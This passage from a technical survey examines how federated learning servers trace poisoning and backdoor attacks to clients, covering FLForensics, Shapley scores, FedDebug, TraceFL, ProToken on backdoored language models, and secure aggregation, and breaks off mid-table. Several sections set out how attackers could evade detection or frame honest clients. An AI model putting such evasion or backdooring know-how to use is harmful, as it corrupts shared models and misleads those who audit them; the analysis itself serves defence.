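In the earlier three-client example, with a learning rate of 1, suppose that the gradient of the loss on the target input is (0.5, −1.0). Client A's update was (+0.20, −0.10), so its score is −(0.10 + 0.10) = −0.20. B's score is −0.05 and C's is +0.80. Multiplying the scores by the clients' weights in the average gives −0.04, −0.03 and +0.16. These add up to 0.09, the fall in loss that the first-order estimate predicts for the round, so weighted scores would divide the predicted fall among the clients.

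FLForensics lacks this property. It ignores the weights, and in their experiments Jia and colleagues also scaled every update to a length of 1 before computing the scores. C's score is then 1.11, and multiplying C's update by five or by a hundredth doesn't change it. The score therefore measures how closely a client's updates pointed towards the error, but not how much of the error the client caused. To make a claim about how much the client caused, an investigator has to repeat the calculation with the logged weights and the unscaled updates.

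Influence scores also weight training rounds unequally. As the model becomes confident in the wrong label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, so the rounds before the model learned the backdoor tend to contribute most to the score. An attacker that joined later and only maintained the backdoor could therefore receive a low score.

### Honest clients rich in the target label

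Honest clients with many examples of the attacker's label also score high, because their correctly labelled data push the model towards that label on almost any input. In the image experiments of Jia and colleagues, each of the ten labels had its own group of clients. In the group for the attacker's label, about half of each client's images carried that label, compared with about 6% in the other groups.

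When the researchers used only $s_i$ and flagged every cluster with a positive average, they found all the attackers on CIFAR-10 but also flagged 9 or 10 of the 80 honest clients. Ten is the average size of a label group, so the flagged honest clients were probably the label-rich ones.

FLForensics separates the two kinds of client with a second score, $s'_i$, which uses the same formula and label $y$ but replaces $x$ with a non-target input $x'$. A label-rich honest client should score high on both inputs. An attacker that has trained the model to respond to a trigger should score high on the target input and low on the non-target input, which lacks the trigger.

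| Client | Score on target input, $s_i$ | Score on non-target input, $s'_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | high | low |
| Honest, rich in the target label | high | high |
| Other honest | low | low |

The server may have no real examples, so the default non-target input is an image of random pixels or a tweet of random words. Real examples with the target label gave similar results. They helped most on Sentiment140, where they cut the number of honest clients flagged under the edge attack from 3 to 1.

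### From scores to accusations

The server now has two numbers for each client. It turns them into accusations as follows:

1. It divides each $s_i$ by the range of all the $s_i$, and each $s'_i$ by the range of all the $s'_i$. Without this scaling, whichever score varied more would dominate the distances between clients.
2. It runs HDBSCAN on the scaled pairs, which gives a number of clusters and possibly some outliers.
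3. It keeps the clusters whose average $s_i$ is positive. The others cannot have pushed the model towards the error on average.
4. For each remaining cluster $c_j$, it computes the ratio of the summed scores:

$$r_j = \frac{\sum_{i \in c_j} s'_i}{\sum_{i \in c_j} s_i}$$

5. It computes the same ratio over all the remaining clusters together and uses it as the threshold, $T$.
6. It flags every client in a cluster whose ratio is at or below $T$. It also flags any outlier whose own ratio, $s'_i / s_i$, is at or below $T$.

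Suppose ten clients have the following scores, and the minimum cluster size is small enough for each group to form its own cluster.

| Clients | Scores $(s_i, s'_i)$ | Sum of $s_i$ | Sum of $s'_i$ | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attackers | (8, 1) | 16 | 2 | 0.125 | flagged |
| 3 honest, label-rich | (5, 6) | 15 | 18 | 1.2 | cleared |
| 5 other honest | (−1, −1) | −5 | −5 | not used | cleared in step 3 |

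The threshold is (2 + 18) / (16 + 15) = 0.645. The attackers' ratio is below it and the label-rich clients' ratio is above it, so the server flags only the attackers.

### The threshold always finds somebody to accuse

The threshold in step 5 comes from the clusters under suspicion, so the operator does not have to choose a number. But this also makes it relative. Write $S_j$ for the sum of the $s_i$ in cluster $j$. Then

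$$T = \frac{\sum_j S_j\, r_j}{\sum_j S_j}$$

Step 3 keeps only clusters with positive $S_j$, so $T$ is a weighted average of their ratios. An average cannot be smaller than its smallest value, so at least one cluster's ratio is at or below the threshold $T$. FLForensics therefore accuses at least one cluster whenever some cluster has a positive average score, even if all the clients are honest.

If only one cluster has a positive average, its ratio equals the threshold and the server flags it. Suppose there is one attacker at (8, 1) instead of two. A single client cannot form a cluster, so HDBSCAN treats it as an outlier. The three label-rich clients are now the only positive cluster, which raises the threshold to 1.2. The server correctly flags the attacker, but it also flags the three label-rich clients, which are honest.

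The minimum cluster size matters when attackers are few. Jia and colleagues set it to 7, and their tests with 100 clients always included at least 10 malicious ones. For ImageNet-Fruits, which had 40 clients, 8 of them malicious, they entered every client's scores twice before clustering. They did not test smaller shares of malicious clients because they consider such attacks ineffective. But Chen and colleagues regard 1% to 10% as the realistic range, and with a minimum of 7, five attackers among 100 clients could not form their own cluster. A group of three laboratories would produce no clusters, and so no threshold.

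Something similar seems to have happened in two tests where the attack failed, one with a white square of 2×2 pixels as the trigger and the other with a black pattern. In both tests, the attack success rate was 0.1% or less, and FLForensics missed all 20 malicious clients and flagged 10 of the 80 honest ones. The model had not learned the backdoor, so probably only the label-rich clients had positive scores.

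The relative threshold can also cause the server to miss attackers. If two clusters of attackers have ratios of 0.1 and 0.3 and carry equal weight, the threshold is 0.2 and the server misses the second cluster. A cluster of honest, label-rich clients can prevent this. With a ratio of 1.2 and the same weight, it raises the threshold to 0.53, and the server catches both clusters of attackers. An attacker could counter this by adding a group of decoys with very high scores and a very low ratio, which would lower the average.

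#### Outliers with negative scores

A different problem with the outlier rule in step 6 is that neither the pseudocode nor the accompanying text requires an outlier's $s_i$ to be positive, although step 3 removes clusters with a negative average. For example, the updates from an honest outlier at (−1, 2) pushed the model away from the wrong label on the target input, which is evidence in the client's favour. But the outlier's ratio is −2, below the threshold of 0.645, so the server flags it.

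An honest client should produce such scores. According to the informal description that accompanies the formal definition of poisoning, an honest update does not make the wrong label more likely for the target input, so the first score is zero or less. It also does not make the target label less likely on inputs that really have that label, so the second score is zero or more. The server could avoid these false accusations by clearing every outlier whose $s_i$ is not positive. The low false positive rates in the experiments suggest that few honest clients became outliers with such scores, or that the software contained a check that the paper omits.

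### Checking that the input is a target input

Models also make errors that poisoning didn't cause. FLForensics would still flag a cluster of clients as malicious for such an error, so the server first has to decide whether poisoning was the cause.

Jia and colleagues adapted their scores to recognise errors that have nothing to do with a backdoor. For such an error, the misclassified input should behave much like the non-target input, so each cluster's two scores should be similar. The server therefore treats the error as ordinary if every cluster with a positive average has a ratio between 0.2 and 5. In the ten-client example, the attackers' ratio of 0.125 is outside this range, so the server would continue investigating.

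The test correctly classified 96% of 50 target inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary errors. In a deployed system, though, ordinary errors may be far more common. If 10 of 1,000 reported errors involved a target input, the test would flag nearly all 10, but also about 20 ordinary errors, so about two out of three investigations would have no culprit to find.

Poison Forensics has a comparable check, which rules out poisoning as the cause if forgetting either of the first two clusters changes the wrong prediction. The check made no mistakes on 100 ordinary errors from each of five datasets. It also correctly ruled out poisoning for inputs that an attacker had altered to fool a model trained on clean data.

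None of these tests covered a false report. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might craft an input that leads the investigation to an innocent data provider, and they want a person to confirm any result before anyone acts on it. Jia and colleagues leave crafted inputs to future work. In a consortium whose members can report errors to the server, a member could use a false report to get a rival expelled.

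### What the theorems prove

Jia and colleagues also give theorems to explain why the scores separate attackers from honest clients. These rest on a formal definition of poisoning. For every checkpoint $t$, malicious client $i$ and honest client $j$, it requires

$$\ell(x,y;w_t + g_t^{(i)}) \le \ell(x,y;w_t + g_t^{(j)})$$

$$\ell(x',y;w_t + g_t^{(i)}) \ge \ell(x',y;w_t + g_t^{(j)})$$

The malicious client's update would make the wrong label on the target input at least as likely as the honest client's update would. On a non-target input whose true label is $y$, the malicious update would make $y$ no more likely than the honest update would.

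The theorems need some further assumptions:

- The loss is linear in the parameters over a distance as large as one client's update.
- Every client takes part in every checkpoint round.
- The non-target input is a real example with the target label.

From these it follows that malicious clients have an $s_i$ at least as high as that of ordinary honest clients, and that their gap, $s'_i - s_i$, is no larger than that of any honest client. The proof is short. Under linearity, an update $g$ changes the loss by $\nabla\ell^\top g$, so the first inequality becomes

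$$\nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)} \le \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^\top g_t^{(j)}$$

Multiplying both sides by $-\alpha_t$ and summing over the checkpoints gives $s_i \ge s_j$. Every client must take part because both sums must cover the same rounds. The same steps turn the second inequality into $s'_i \le s'_j$, and the two results together give the gap. By a separate theorem, if label-rich honest clients make the target label more likely than other honest clients do, their $s_i$ is at least as high.

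FLForensics uses the ratio of the scores rather than their difference, so it adds a corollary that $s'_i/s_i \le s'_j/s_j$ when $s_i$ and $s_j$ are both positive. The corollary omits a necessary condition, that the honest client's second score is non-negative. A malicious client at (4, −1) and an honest one at (1, −1) satisfy the stated conditions, but their ratios are −0.25 and −1, which reverses the inequality.

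The theorems assume most of what they prove, because the definition already requires attackers to serve the target input better than honest clients at every checkpoint. The result for scores then follows by linearity. An attacker that behaves honestly in some rounds may not fit the definition. The theorems also establish only how the clients rank, not that they form separate clusters or that the threshold falls between them. In the experiments, the non-target input was usually random and the updates had been scaled to equal length, and the theorems cover neither condition.

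The definition also doesn't require intent. A hospital that accidentally mislabels every scan from one scanner could satisfy both inequalities, because the scanner's characteristic noise could act as the trigger.

### Results on five datasets

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on the five datasets and three attacks they had used against FLAME and FLDetector. The table gives the range of false positive rates across the three attacks. Poison Forensics had access to the clients' training data.

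| Dataset | Poison Forensics | Target-input score only | FLForensics, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.5–22.5% | 11.3–12.5% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0–12.5% | 0–10.0% | 0% |
| MNIST | 10.0–32.5% | 10.0–12.5% | 0% |
| Sentiment140 | 1.3–27.5% | 10.0–12.5% | 0–3.8% |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 0–37.5% | 12.5–15.6% | 0–3.1% |

FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 tests. It missed attackers only under the edge attack, where it missed 2 of 20 on CIFAR-10 and 1 of 8 on ImageNet-Fruits. The second score made the largest difference because it removed most of the false accusations. Poison Forensics did slightly better in one test, the scaling attack on Sentiment140, where it flagged one honest client and FLForensics flagged two.

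The remaining tests used CIFAR-10 and, except where noted, the scaling attack. FLForensics flagged no honest clients when 10% to 40% of clients were malicious, but it missed 1 of 30 attackers at 30% and 2 of 40 at 40%. It made no errors when each label's own group received 10%, 30% or 50% of that label's images, where 10% corresponds to IID data. At 70% it missed 3 of the 20 attackers, possibly because some of them belonged to the group rich in the target label. Their clean images would have raised their second score and made them look like the group's other clients.

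FLForensics also worked when the server had used robust aggregation during training. With FLAME, it found every attacker, but it also flagged 3 of the 80 honest clients under the scaling attack and 8 under the edge attack. It made no errors when attackers multiplied their updates by factors between 0.5 and 40. This is expected because the server had scaled all the updates to the same length.

These results are strong, but the tests on each dataset started from one randomly chosen target input, whereas Shan and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 inputs for each attack. Eighty honest clients are also too few to rule out a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 3% and errors were independent, about one test in eleven would still show no false positives. Errors are probably not independent, because FLForensics usually flags or clears a whole cluster at once.

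The same idea also improved tracing in centralised training. Jia and colleagues treated each training example as a client and its gradient as the update. They used about 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with unbalanced labels, and the attacker's label was one of the common ones. FLForensics wrongly flagged 0.8% of the clean images, compared with 18.9% for Poison Forensics.

### Attackers who try to escape

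An attacker who knows about FLForensics could attack less often or use a less conspicuous trigger. Jia and colleagues tried several such changes on CIFAR-10, with 80 honest and 20 malicious clients.

| What the attackers did | Attack success rate | Honest clients flagged | Malicious clients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked in every round | 68.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked in every 2nd round | 73.1% | 0 | 0 |
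| Attacked in every 5th round | 73.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked in every 10th round | 11.6% | 10 | 0 |
| Attacked in each round with 80% probability | 61.2% | 0 | 1 |
| Attacked in each round with 50% probability | 54.5% | 1 | 2 |
| Attacked in each round with 20% probability | 20.0% | 1 | 7 |
| Placed the trigger at random | 10.2% | 0 | 6 |
| Used a small trigger, 3×3 pixels | 14.2% | 0 | 0 |

According to the FLForensics paper, attackers can evade detection only by making the attack weak. Most of the results in its table fit this. Among attackers that still had some success, those that attacked with 20% probability reduced detection the most. FLForensics missed 35% of them, but the attack success rate fell to 20%.

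Whether a 20% success rate is harmless depends on the application. If the attacker can add the trigger to any image and retry, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 67% of the time. The edge attack in the main experiment succeeded on only 17.4% of CIFAR-10 target inputs, and the researchers still considered it worth tracing. Attackers' success also falls slowly at first as they become less active. Those active in half of the rounds kept four fifths of their success, and 2 of the 20 went undetected.

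The tests in which clients attacked at regular intervals may overstate how well FLForensics works. The server saved a checkpoint every tenth round. If the attackers counted from the same round, every checkpoint fell on an attack round, and the log held as much evidence as if they had attacked constantly. That would explain why FLForensics caught everyone who attacked every second round but missed some who attacked in a random half of the rounds.

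None of the attackers in these tests tried to manipulate the scores. Attackers could do so by imitating a label-rich client, adding many correctly labelled images of the target label to the malicious clients' data. This would raise $s'_i$ and might barely weaken the attack. In the ten-client example, attackers at (8, 7) would still be caught, because their ratio of 0.875 is below the new threshold of 1.03. But at (8, 10), their ratio would be 1.25 and the threshold 1.226, so the server would clear them and flag the three honest label-rich clients, whose ratio is still 1.2. This attack falls outside the definition of poisoning, so the theorems do not rule it out. Experiments would be needed to show how far attackers can raise $s'_i$ before the backdoor weakens.

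### Correct labels and untargeted attacks

In most of these attacks, the poisoned examples carry the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the images but leaves their labels correct, so someone inspecting the client's data might see nothing wrong. Jia and colleagues altered pictures of cats so that the model's internal representation of them resembled that of dogs, and kept the label "cat". FLForensics found all 20 malicious clients and flagged 5 of the 80 honest ones. It can detect such attacks because it examines how training changed the model, and the poisoned images must push the model towards the error to work.

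Jia and colleagues found FLForensics ineffective against untargeted poisoning and leave the problem open. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on everything and has no particular target input, so a misclassified image is no different from the non-target input used for comparison. The two scores then carry the same information and cannot separate attackers from label-rich clients.

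## Measuring contribution by neurons and by leaving clients out

An influence score estimates how far a client's updates pushed the model towards an error. An investigator can test causation more directly by rebuilding the model without that client and checking whether the error disappears. Researchers developed such scores mainly to share out rewards among clients, but several now use them to look for poisoning. Other methods leave the model unchanged and attribute a share of each neuron's output to each client. A neuron is a unit of a neural network that multiplies its inputs by parameters and adds up the results.

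### Leave-one-out and Shapley scores

Both scores start from a function $v(S)$, the value of a model built from only the clients in the group $S$. Reward schemes usually measure value by the model's accuracy on test data. For a backdoor, which hardly changes ordinary accuracy, the server would instead use the probability that the model gives the wrong label to the target input.

The leave-one-out score is the amount by which the value falls when client $k$ is missing and everybody else stays:

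$$\text{LOO}_k = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{k\})$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ clients. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, is the amount that client $k$ adds on average if the clients join one at a time in random order:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the clients in $S$ have joined before $k$.

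Suppose that clients P and Q carry the same backdoor and client H is honest. Either attacker alone can make the model give the wrong label, so $v$ is 1 for any group that contains P or Q and 0 otherwise. If the server leaves out P, Q still keeps the backdoor in the model, so P's leave-one-out score is 1 − 1 = 0. Q scores 0 for the same reason. H also scores 0, so the leave-one-out scores don't distinguish the attackers from the honest client.

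The Shapley value averages over the six possible orders:

| Order of joining | P adds | Q adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, H | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P, H, Q | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H, P, Q | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, P, H | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q, H, P | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| H, Q, P | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each attacker gets half the blame, and the scores add up to the total damage. But if 20 clients carried the same backdoor, each would get only 1/20 of it, and a server that flagged clients above a fixed score might miss them all.

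Now suppose that P and Q each carry half of a trigger and the backdoor works only if both take part. The Shapley values are still 1/2 each, while the leave-one-out scores rise to 1 each. The Shapley value alone therefore doesn't show whether excluding one client would have prevented the error.

### The number of models to evaluate

Leave-one-out needs the full model and one more for each client. An exact Shapley value needs a model for every possible group.

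| Clients | Leave-one-out, $n + 1$ | Shapley value, $2^n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 101 | about 10³⁰ |

Three laboratories could perhaps train eight models. For larger groups, *Secure-CHG* (2026) calls retraining computationally prohibitive and replaces it with a formula based on the updates and on how difficult the clients' examples are for the model. Retraining also needs the clients to take part again, and a guilty client could behave honestly the second time.

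The usual shortcut is to score each round separately. The server recombines the updates it already has, leaving some out, and adds up the scores over the rounds. Doing this after training requires a log of individual updates. The total does not include the effect that a client's absence would have had on later rounds.

Sampling reduces the work further. In *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, Kuznetsov and Wang (2026) estimated the Shapley values of the ten clients in each round from 20 random orders. This takes at most 182 evaluations instead of 1,024.

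### Using the scores to find poisoning

*FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) uses Shapley values to exclude clients during training. The server estimates the values on its own test data, keeps a running average for each client, splits the clients into two groups by score, and leaves the lower group out of the model. In the reported tests, 20 clients trained on MNIST, each with only three of the ten digits, and the attackers reversed the signs of their parameters. Accuracy stayed close to the attack-free level even when half of the clients were malicious. FedSV doesn't need an honest majority, because the server uses its test data to judge which updates are good.

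These results are less informative about false accusations. FedSV can keep all clients in one group if splitting them improves the fit by less than a penalty, but Otmani and colleagues set that penalty to zero in their experiments. Two groups always fit at least as well as one, so the server would exclude somebody in every round even if all clients were honest. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also describes FedSV as sensitive to noise.

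Kuznetsov and Wang report more about honest clients. In their method, FedTSV, the server trains briefly on 500 validation images and uses the resulting update as a reference. A group of clients has a high value if its average update is close to the reference. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, of which 20 or 50 trained on systematically swapped labels. With 20 attackers, every attacker ended with a weight of zero, but so did many honest clients with non-IID data. In the same tests, leave-one-out gave most honest clients a substantial weight, but it also gave most attackers a small positive one. A weight of zero in FedTSV means that a client did little to move the model towards the server's 500 images, so an honest hospital could also receive one if those images don't include the disease in its data.

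Shapley estimates can also fail to separate an attacker from honest clients. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, trained five clients on IID data from CIFAR-10, one of them with flipped labels. The estimates, scaled to add up to 1, averaged 0.192 for the attacker and 0.191 to 0.222 for the honest clients, with standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.06. In another test, where the share of random labels rose from client to client, a client with three quarters of its labels randomised had the highest average estimate. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) attributes the uncertainty in such estimates to randomness in the approximation and the training.

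A simpler score, based on the cosine similarity between each client's model and the global model, separated the attacker from the honest clients in the label-flipping test. The attacker scored 0.188 and the honest clients 0.203, with little variation between runs. However, a cosine-based method in Kuznetsov and Wang's experiments gave several attackers large weights, and gave one of them the largest weight of all. Attackers were probably much harder to spot in those experiments, which had 20 among 100 clients with mixed data, than in the label-flipping test, which had one among five clients with similar data.

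The server's aggregation rule also affects the scores. When Pejo and colleagues used Zeno, a form of robust aggregation, the label-flipping client received the highest average Shapley estimate of the five, 0.210. They explain that robust aggregation had weakened the client's update so much that it no longer looked harmful. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of the harm the client did, but a poor guide to whether its data were poisoned.

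### Gaming the scores

A client that knows how the server measures contribution can send updates designed to score well. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presents the first such attack, which aims to earn larger rewards rather than plant a backdoor. A client with poor data predicts the next global model from a few earlier ones and sends an update that points towards it. The update looks valuable because it resembles the average, although the client learned little from its own data. ACE raised the attackers' scores under five methods of measuring contribution without reducing the global model's accuracy, and six countermeasures failed to stop it.

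Pejo and colleagues designed attacks on leave-one-out and Shapley scores. In one, the attacker uses the server's validation data to choose the update that maximises its own score. This raised the attacker's leave-one-out score on IID data by 2,120% on average, but the absolute increase was only 0.0037 because the score started near zero. The update also tended to improve the global model, so Pejo and colleagues question whether this counts as malicious.

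Their other attack is more worrying for client attribution because it lowers the score of a chosen rival. A server that flagged clients with low scores might accuse the victim. The attack worked with only 1–3% of the validation data and was most effective on non-IID data, where the victim's updates were easier to single out. However, the attacker's own score fell even further than the victim's, and repeating the attack damaged the model enough for the server to notice. Both attacks assume the attacker can see the other clients' updates before the server combines them.

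Clients that calculate their own scores can report false ones. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) tested this in peer-to-peer learning, with attackers who added a fixed amount to their own scores or inflated each other's. Its check made no errors against attackers acting alone, but the tests did not cover attackers who adapt to avoid detection. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) warns of the same weakness when secure aggregation forces clients to calculate their own leave-one-out scores.

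### Comparing neurons with FedDebug

*FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) leaves clients out of a comparison rather than out of the global model. The server runs random images through each client's model and records which neurons respond strongly. It then leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that respond strongly in every remaining model. If one faulty client behaves differently from the rest, the count should be highest when that client is left out, so FedDebug identifies the client whose absence gives the highest count as faulty.

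FedDebug found a single faulty client in every test with 10 to 50 clients, but all of that client's labels had been changed. When only 40% were wrong, accuracy fell to about 58% for one type of network and 87.5% for another. In tests with up to seven faulty clients, the server removed one client at a time and repeated the search, and accuracy was 90.3%. The non-IID tests varied how much data each client had but distributed the labels at random, so they did not include an honest client with an unusual mix of labels, such as a specialist hospital. The algorithm also flags a client every time, even when none is faulty.

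### TraceFL step by step

In *TraceFL* (2025), the same researchers start from a particular prediction of the global model. The server needs that model, the clients' models from the same round and their weights in the average. It calculates the contributions as follows:

1. It runs the input through the global model and records the inputs and output of every neuron.
2. It calculates how much the prediction would change if each neuron's output changed slightly. For neuron $j$, this gradient is $c_j = \partial y / \partial z_j$, where $y$ is the model's output and $z_j$ the neuron's output.
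3. It splits each neuron's output among the clients. The global parameters are a weighted average of the clients' parameters, so the weighted sum inside a neuron divides exactly into one part per client.
4. It multiplies each part by the neuron's gradient and adds up the results over all neurons.
5. It converts the totals into shares that add up to 1, and names the client with the largest.

Steps 2 to 4 give client $k$'s contribution:

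$$T_k = p_k \sum_j \beta_j\, c_j \sum_i w^{(k)}_{j,i}\, x_{j,i}$$

Here $p_k$ is the client's weight in the average, $w^{(k)}_{j,i}$ is its parameter for input $i$ of neuron $j$, and $x_{j,i}$ is that input in the global model. The factor $\beta_j$ gives more importance to later layers. The client's final share is $e^{T_k} / \sum_m e^{T_m}$.

Take a single neuron with inputs (1, 2), a gradient of 2 and $\beta = 1$. Its parameters were (0.4, 0.1) before the round.

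| Client | Weight in average | Neuron's parameters after training | Part of the output | Contribution $T_k$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 12% |
| B | 0.6 | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.36 | 0.72 | 19% |
| C | 0.2 | (1.0, 2.0) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 69% |

The three parts add up to 1.5, the global neuron's output before further processing. TraceFL identifies C, which supplied two thirds of that output. The final shares give the same ranking but should not be read as percentages of responsibility. Increasing the gradient from 2 to 4 would raise C's share to 90%, although C would still have supplied two thirds of the output.

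B returned the parameters it had received unchanged, so its update was zero, yet it ranks above A, whose training did change the neuron. This happens because TraceFL scores each client's whole model, meaning the shared starting model plus the client's update. A client with a large weight therefore gets much of the credit or blame for what was already in the starting model.

### TraceFL's results

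Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL on six datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST, two sets of medical images and two of text. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet and DenseNet, and two language models, BERT and OpenAI's original 2018 GPT. The experiments on correct predictions used between 100 and 1,000 clients, usually with ten selected at random in each round. TraceFL's localisation accuracy, the share of predictions for which it named a correct client, averaged 99.1%. It stayed above 99.5% as the number of clients rose from 200 to 1,000.

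The experiments on wrong predictions used ten clients, one of which had one label flipped in its data. The table compares TraceFL with FedDebug on the image datasets. The parameter α controls how evenly the labels are spread across clients, with lower values giving a less even spread.

| Dataset | FedDebug, α = 0.3 | FedDebug, α = 0.7 | FedDebug, α = 1.0 | TraceFL, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
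| Abdominal CT scans | 0% | 21.5% | 44.4% | 100% |
| Colon tissue | 0% | 54.7% | 68.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.0% | 11.3% | 22.0% | 100% |
| MNIST | 14.0% | 86.0% | 36.0% | 100% |

FedDebug averaged 32% accuracy, compared with the 10% expected from naming one of ten clients at random. TraceFL averaged 99.3% when the text datasets are included. The comparison disadvantages FedDebug, which looks for a client whose whole model behaves unusually. Honest clients with uneven data may have looked more unusual than the faulty one. TraceFL also had the advantage of being given the wrong prediction to start from. TraceFL took 3.7 seconds on average, and FedDebug took 1.1.

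Gill and colleagues also tested TraceFL with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the model's parameters to hide the contribution of individual training examples. With GPT and one of the text datasets, TraceFL identified a correct client every time at three noise settings. The global model's accuracy was between 88.8% and 97.9%, so it had kept most of what it had learned despite the noise. Noise can hide a single example without hiding which clients have many examples of a label.

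### What counted as a correct answer

For correct predictions, TraceFL was counted as successful if the client it named held data with the predicted label. This is a lenient test, because many clients may qualify. If 100 clients share CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at α = 0.3, roughly 80% of them should hold at least one image of any given label. If one image is enough, naming a client at random would succeed about as often. TraceFL's 99% is clearly better, but such a high baseline leaves little room for improvement.

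A method can also pass the test while naming the wrong client for a backdoor. If an attacker has taught the model to label marked green cars "bird", a method passes by naming an honest client with many pictures of birds. FLForensics needed its second score to clear this kind of client.

The tests with flipped labels are closer to poisoning, because TraceFL has to find the client with the bad data. There was only one such client, so TraceFL just had to rank it first. It has no cut-off for deciding how many of the highest-ranked clients are responsible. If several attackers divided a backdoor among themselves, each might contribute less than an honest client with many examples of the attackers' target label. The tests also don't distinguish malice from error. Gill and colleagues describe the flipped label in the tissue images as a mistake a hospital could make through misdiagnosis.

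*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models that generate text and to cases where several clients share the same backdoor. It scores the clients for each generated token (a word or part of a word), using only selected later layers, and adds up the scores over the whole response. Two of six clients trained the model to refuse any request that contained a trigger phrase. ProToken's accuracy averaged 98.62%, but naming either client counted as correct, so random naming would have scored 33%. In a larger test, 25 of 55 clients carried the backdoor, and accuracy was 92% for one model and 95% for another, against about 45% for random naming.

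The scores are better evidence that the method can find more than one attacker. In the six-client tests, both backdoored clients consistently scored higher than the four honest ones. But those two clients trained on the same trigger and response, took part in every round and did not try to hide from ProToken.

### Backdoors planted in an earlier round

TraceFL and ProToken compare only the clients whose models went into the global model of one round. If an attacker plants a backdoor in round 10 and then leaves, the model that round 40 starts from already contains the backdoor. TraceFL would divide the backdoor's effect among the clients of round 40, partly according to their weights, and identify one of them as the source even if all were honest. With 1,000 clients and ten selected per round, an attacker takes part in only 1% of rounds, so it will usually be missing from the round under examination.

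The experiments avoid this problem. TraceFL's test for wrong predictions placed the faulty client in the round being examined. In ProToken's larger test, the server selected ten of the 55 clients per round, and the chance that none of the ten carried the backdoor was about 0.1%.

With a longer log, an investigator could run TraceFL on each saved round and look for the first one that produced the wrong prediction. This might work if a single large update inserted the backdoor. But if the backdoor built up over many rounds, the round in which it first succeeded may include none of the clients who contributed most to it.

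## Attribution when secure aggregation hides individual updates

FLDetector, FLForensics and TraceFL all need to read each client's update or model separately. Secure aggregation protects clients' data by showing the server only the sum of a group's updates, which also hides the evidence that could identify a poisoner.

### How the masks cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Marcedone, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol for mobile devices in which clients hide their updates behind random numbers called masks. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret mask. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out when the server adds the two masked updates.

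Suppose the clients in the three-client example mask their weighted updates. A and B share the mask (+5, −3), A and C share (−2, +7), and B and C share (+4, +1).

| Client | Weighted update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+0.04, −0.02) | + (5, −3) + (−2, 7) | (3.04, 3.98) |
| B | (+0.06, 0.00) | − (5, −3) + (4, 1) | (−0.94, 4.00) |
| C | (−0.08, +0.12) | − (−2, 7) − (4, 1) | (−2.08, −7.88) |
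| Sum | (+0.02, +0.10) | (0, 0) | (0.02, 0.10) |

The server gets the correct total but cannot tell which client sent which update. If A and C had swapped updates and their shared mask had been (−1.88, +6.86), the server would have received the same three messages. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number in the range.

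Phones often disconnect in the middle of a round, which leaves uncancelled masks in the sum. *LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2021) explains that the protocol handles this by having each client split the secret behind its masks into pieces and give them to the other clients before sending its update. If C then drops out, the server can rebuild C's masks and remove them once enough of the other clients supply their pieces of C's secret.

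This creates a new risk if C is only slow, because the server could read C's update if it arrived after the server had rebuilt C's masks. Each client therefore adds a second, personal mask and shares pieces of that too. For any client, the server may collect the pieces for the shared masks or for the personal mask, but never both.

The protection also depends on group size. In a group of three laboratories, any one can subtract its own update from the sum to get the total of the other two. Two laboratories that cooperate can work out the third's update exactly.

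### What the server can still work out

If the server sees only the sum of the updates, it cannot measure the distance between two clients' updates, compare a client's update with its earlier ones, or recompute the sum without a particular client. An attacker can therefore send almost any update. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that testing the combined model is also a weak safeguard, since the server may have no validation data.

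The server can still calculate the influence of a whole round. In the earlier example, the gradient of the loss on the target input was (0.5, −1.0), and the clients' weighted influence scores added up to 0.09. The sum of the updates gives the same number, −(0.5 × 0.02 − 1.0 × 0.10) = 0.09. An investigator with the global models and participation lists could find the rounds that pushed the model towards the error and see who took part in them. A client that appeared in harmful rounds unusually often would become a suspect. But this would take many rounds, and it would not work if every client took part in all of them.

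### Group testing with nine clients

Group testing is a way to find a few defective items by testing items in groups, as when a laboratory pools blood samples to look for a virus. A server can do something similar within one round by arranging the clients in overlapping groups and running secure aggregation for each group. For example, if nine clients form a three-by-three grid, the server sees only the three row sums and three column sums.

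| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | client 1 | client 2 | client 3 |
| Row 2 | client 4 | client 5 | client 6 |
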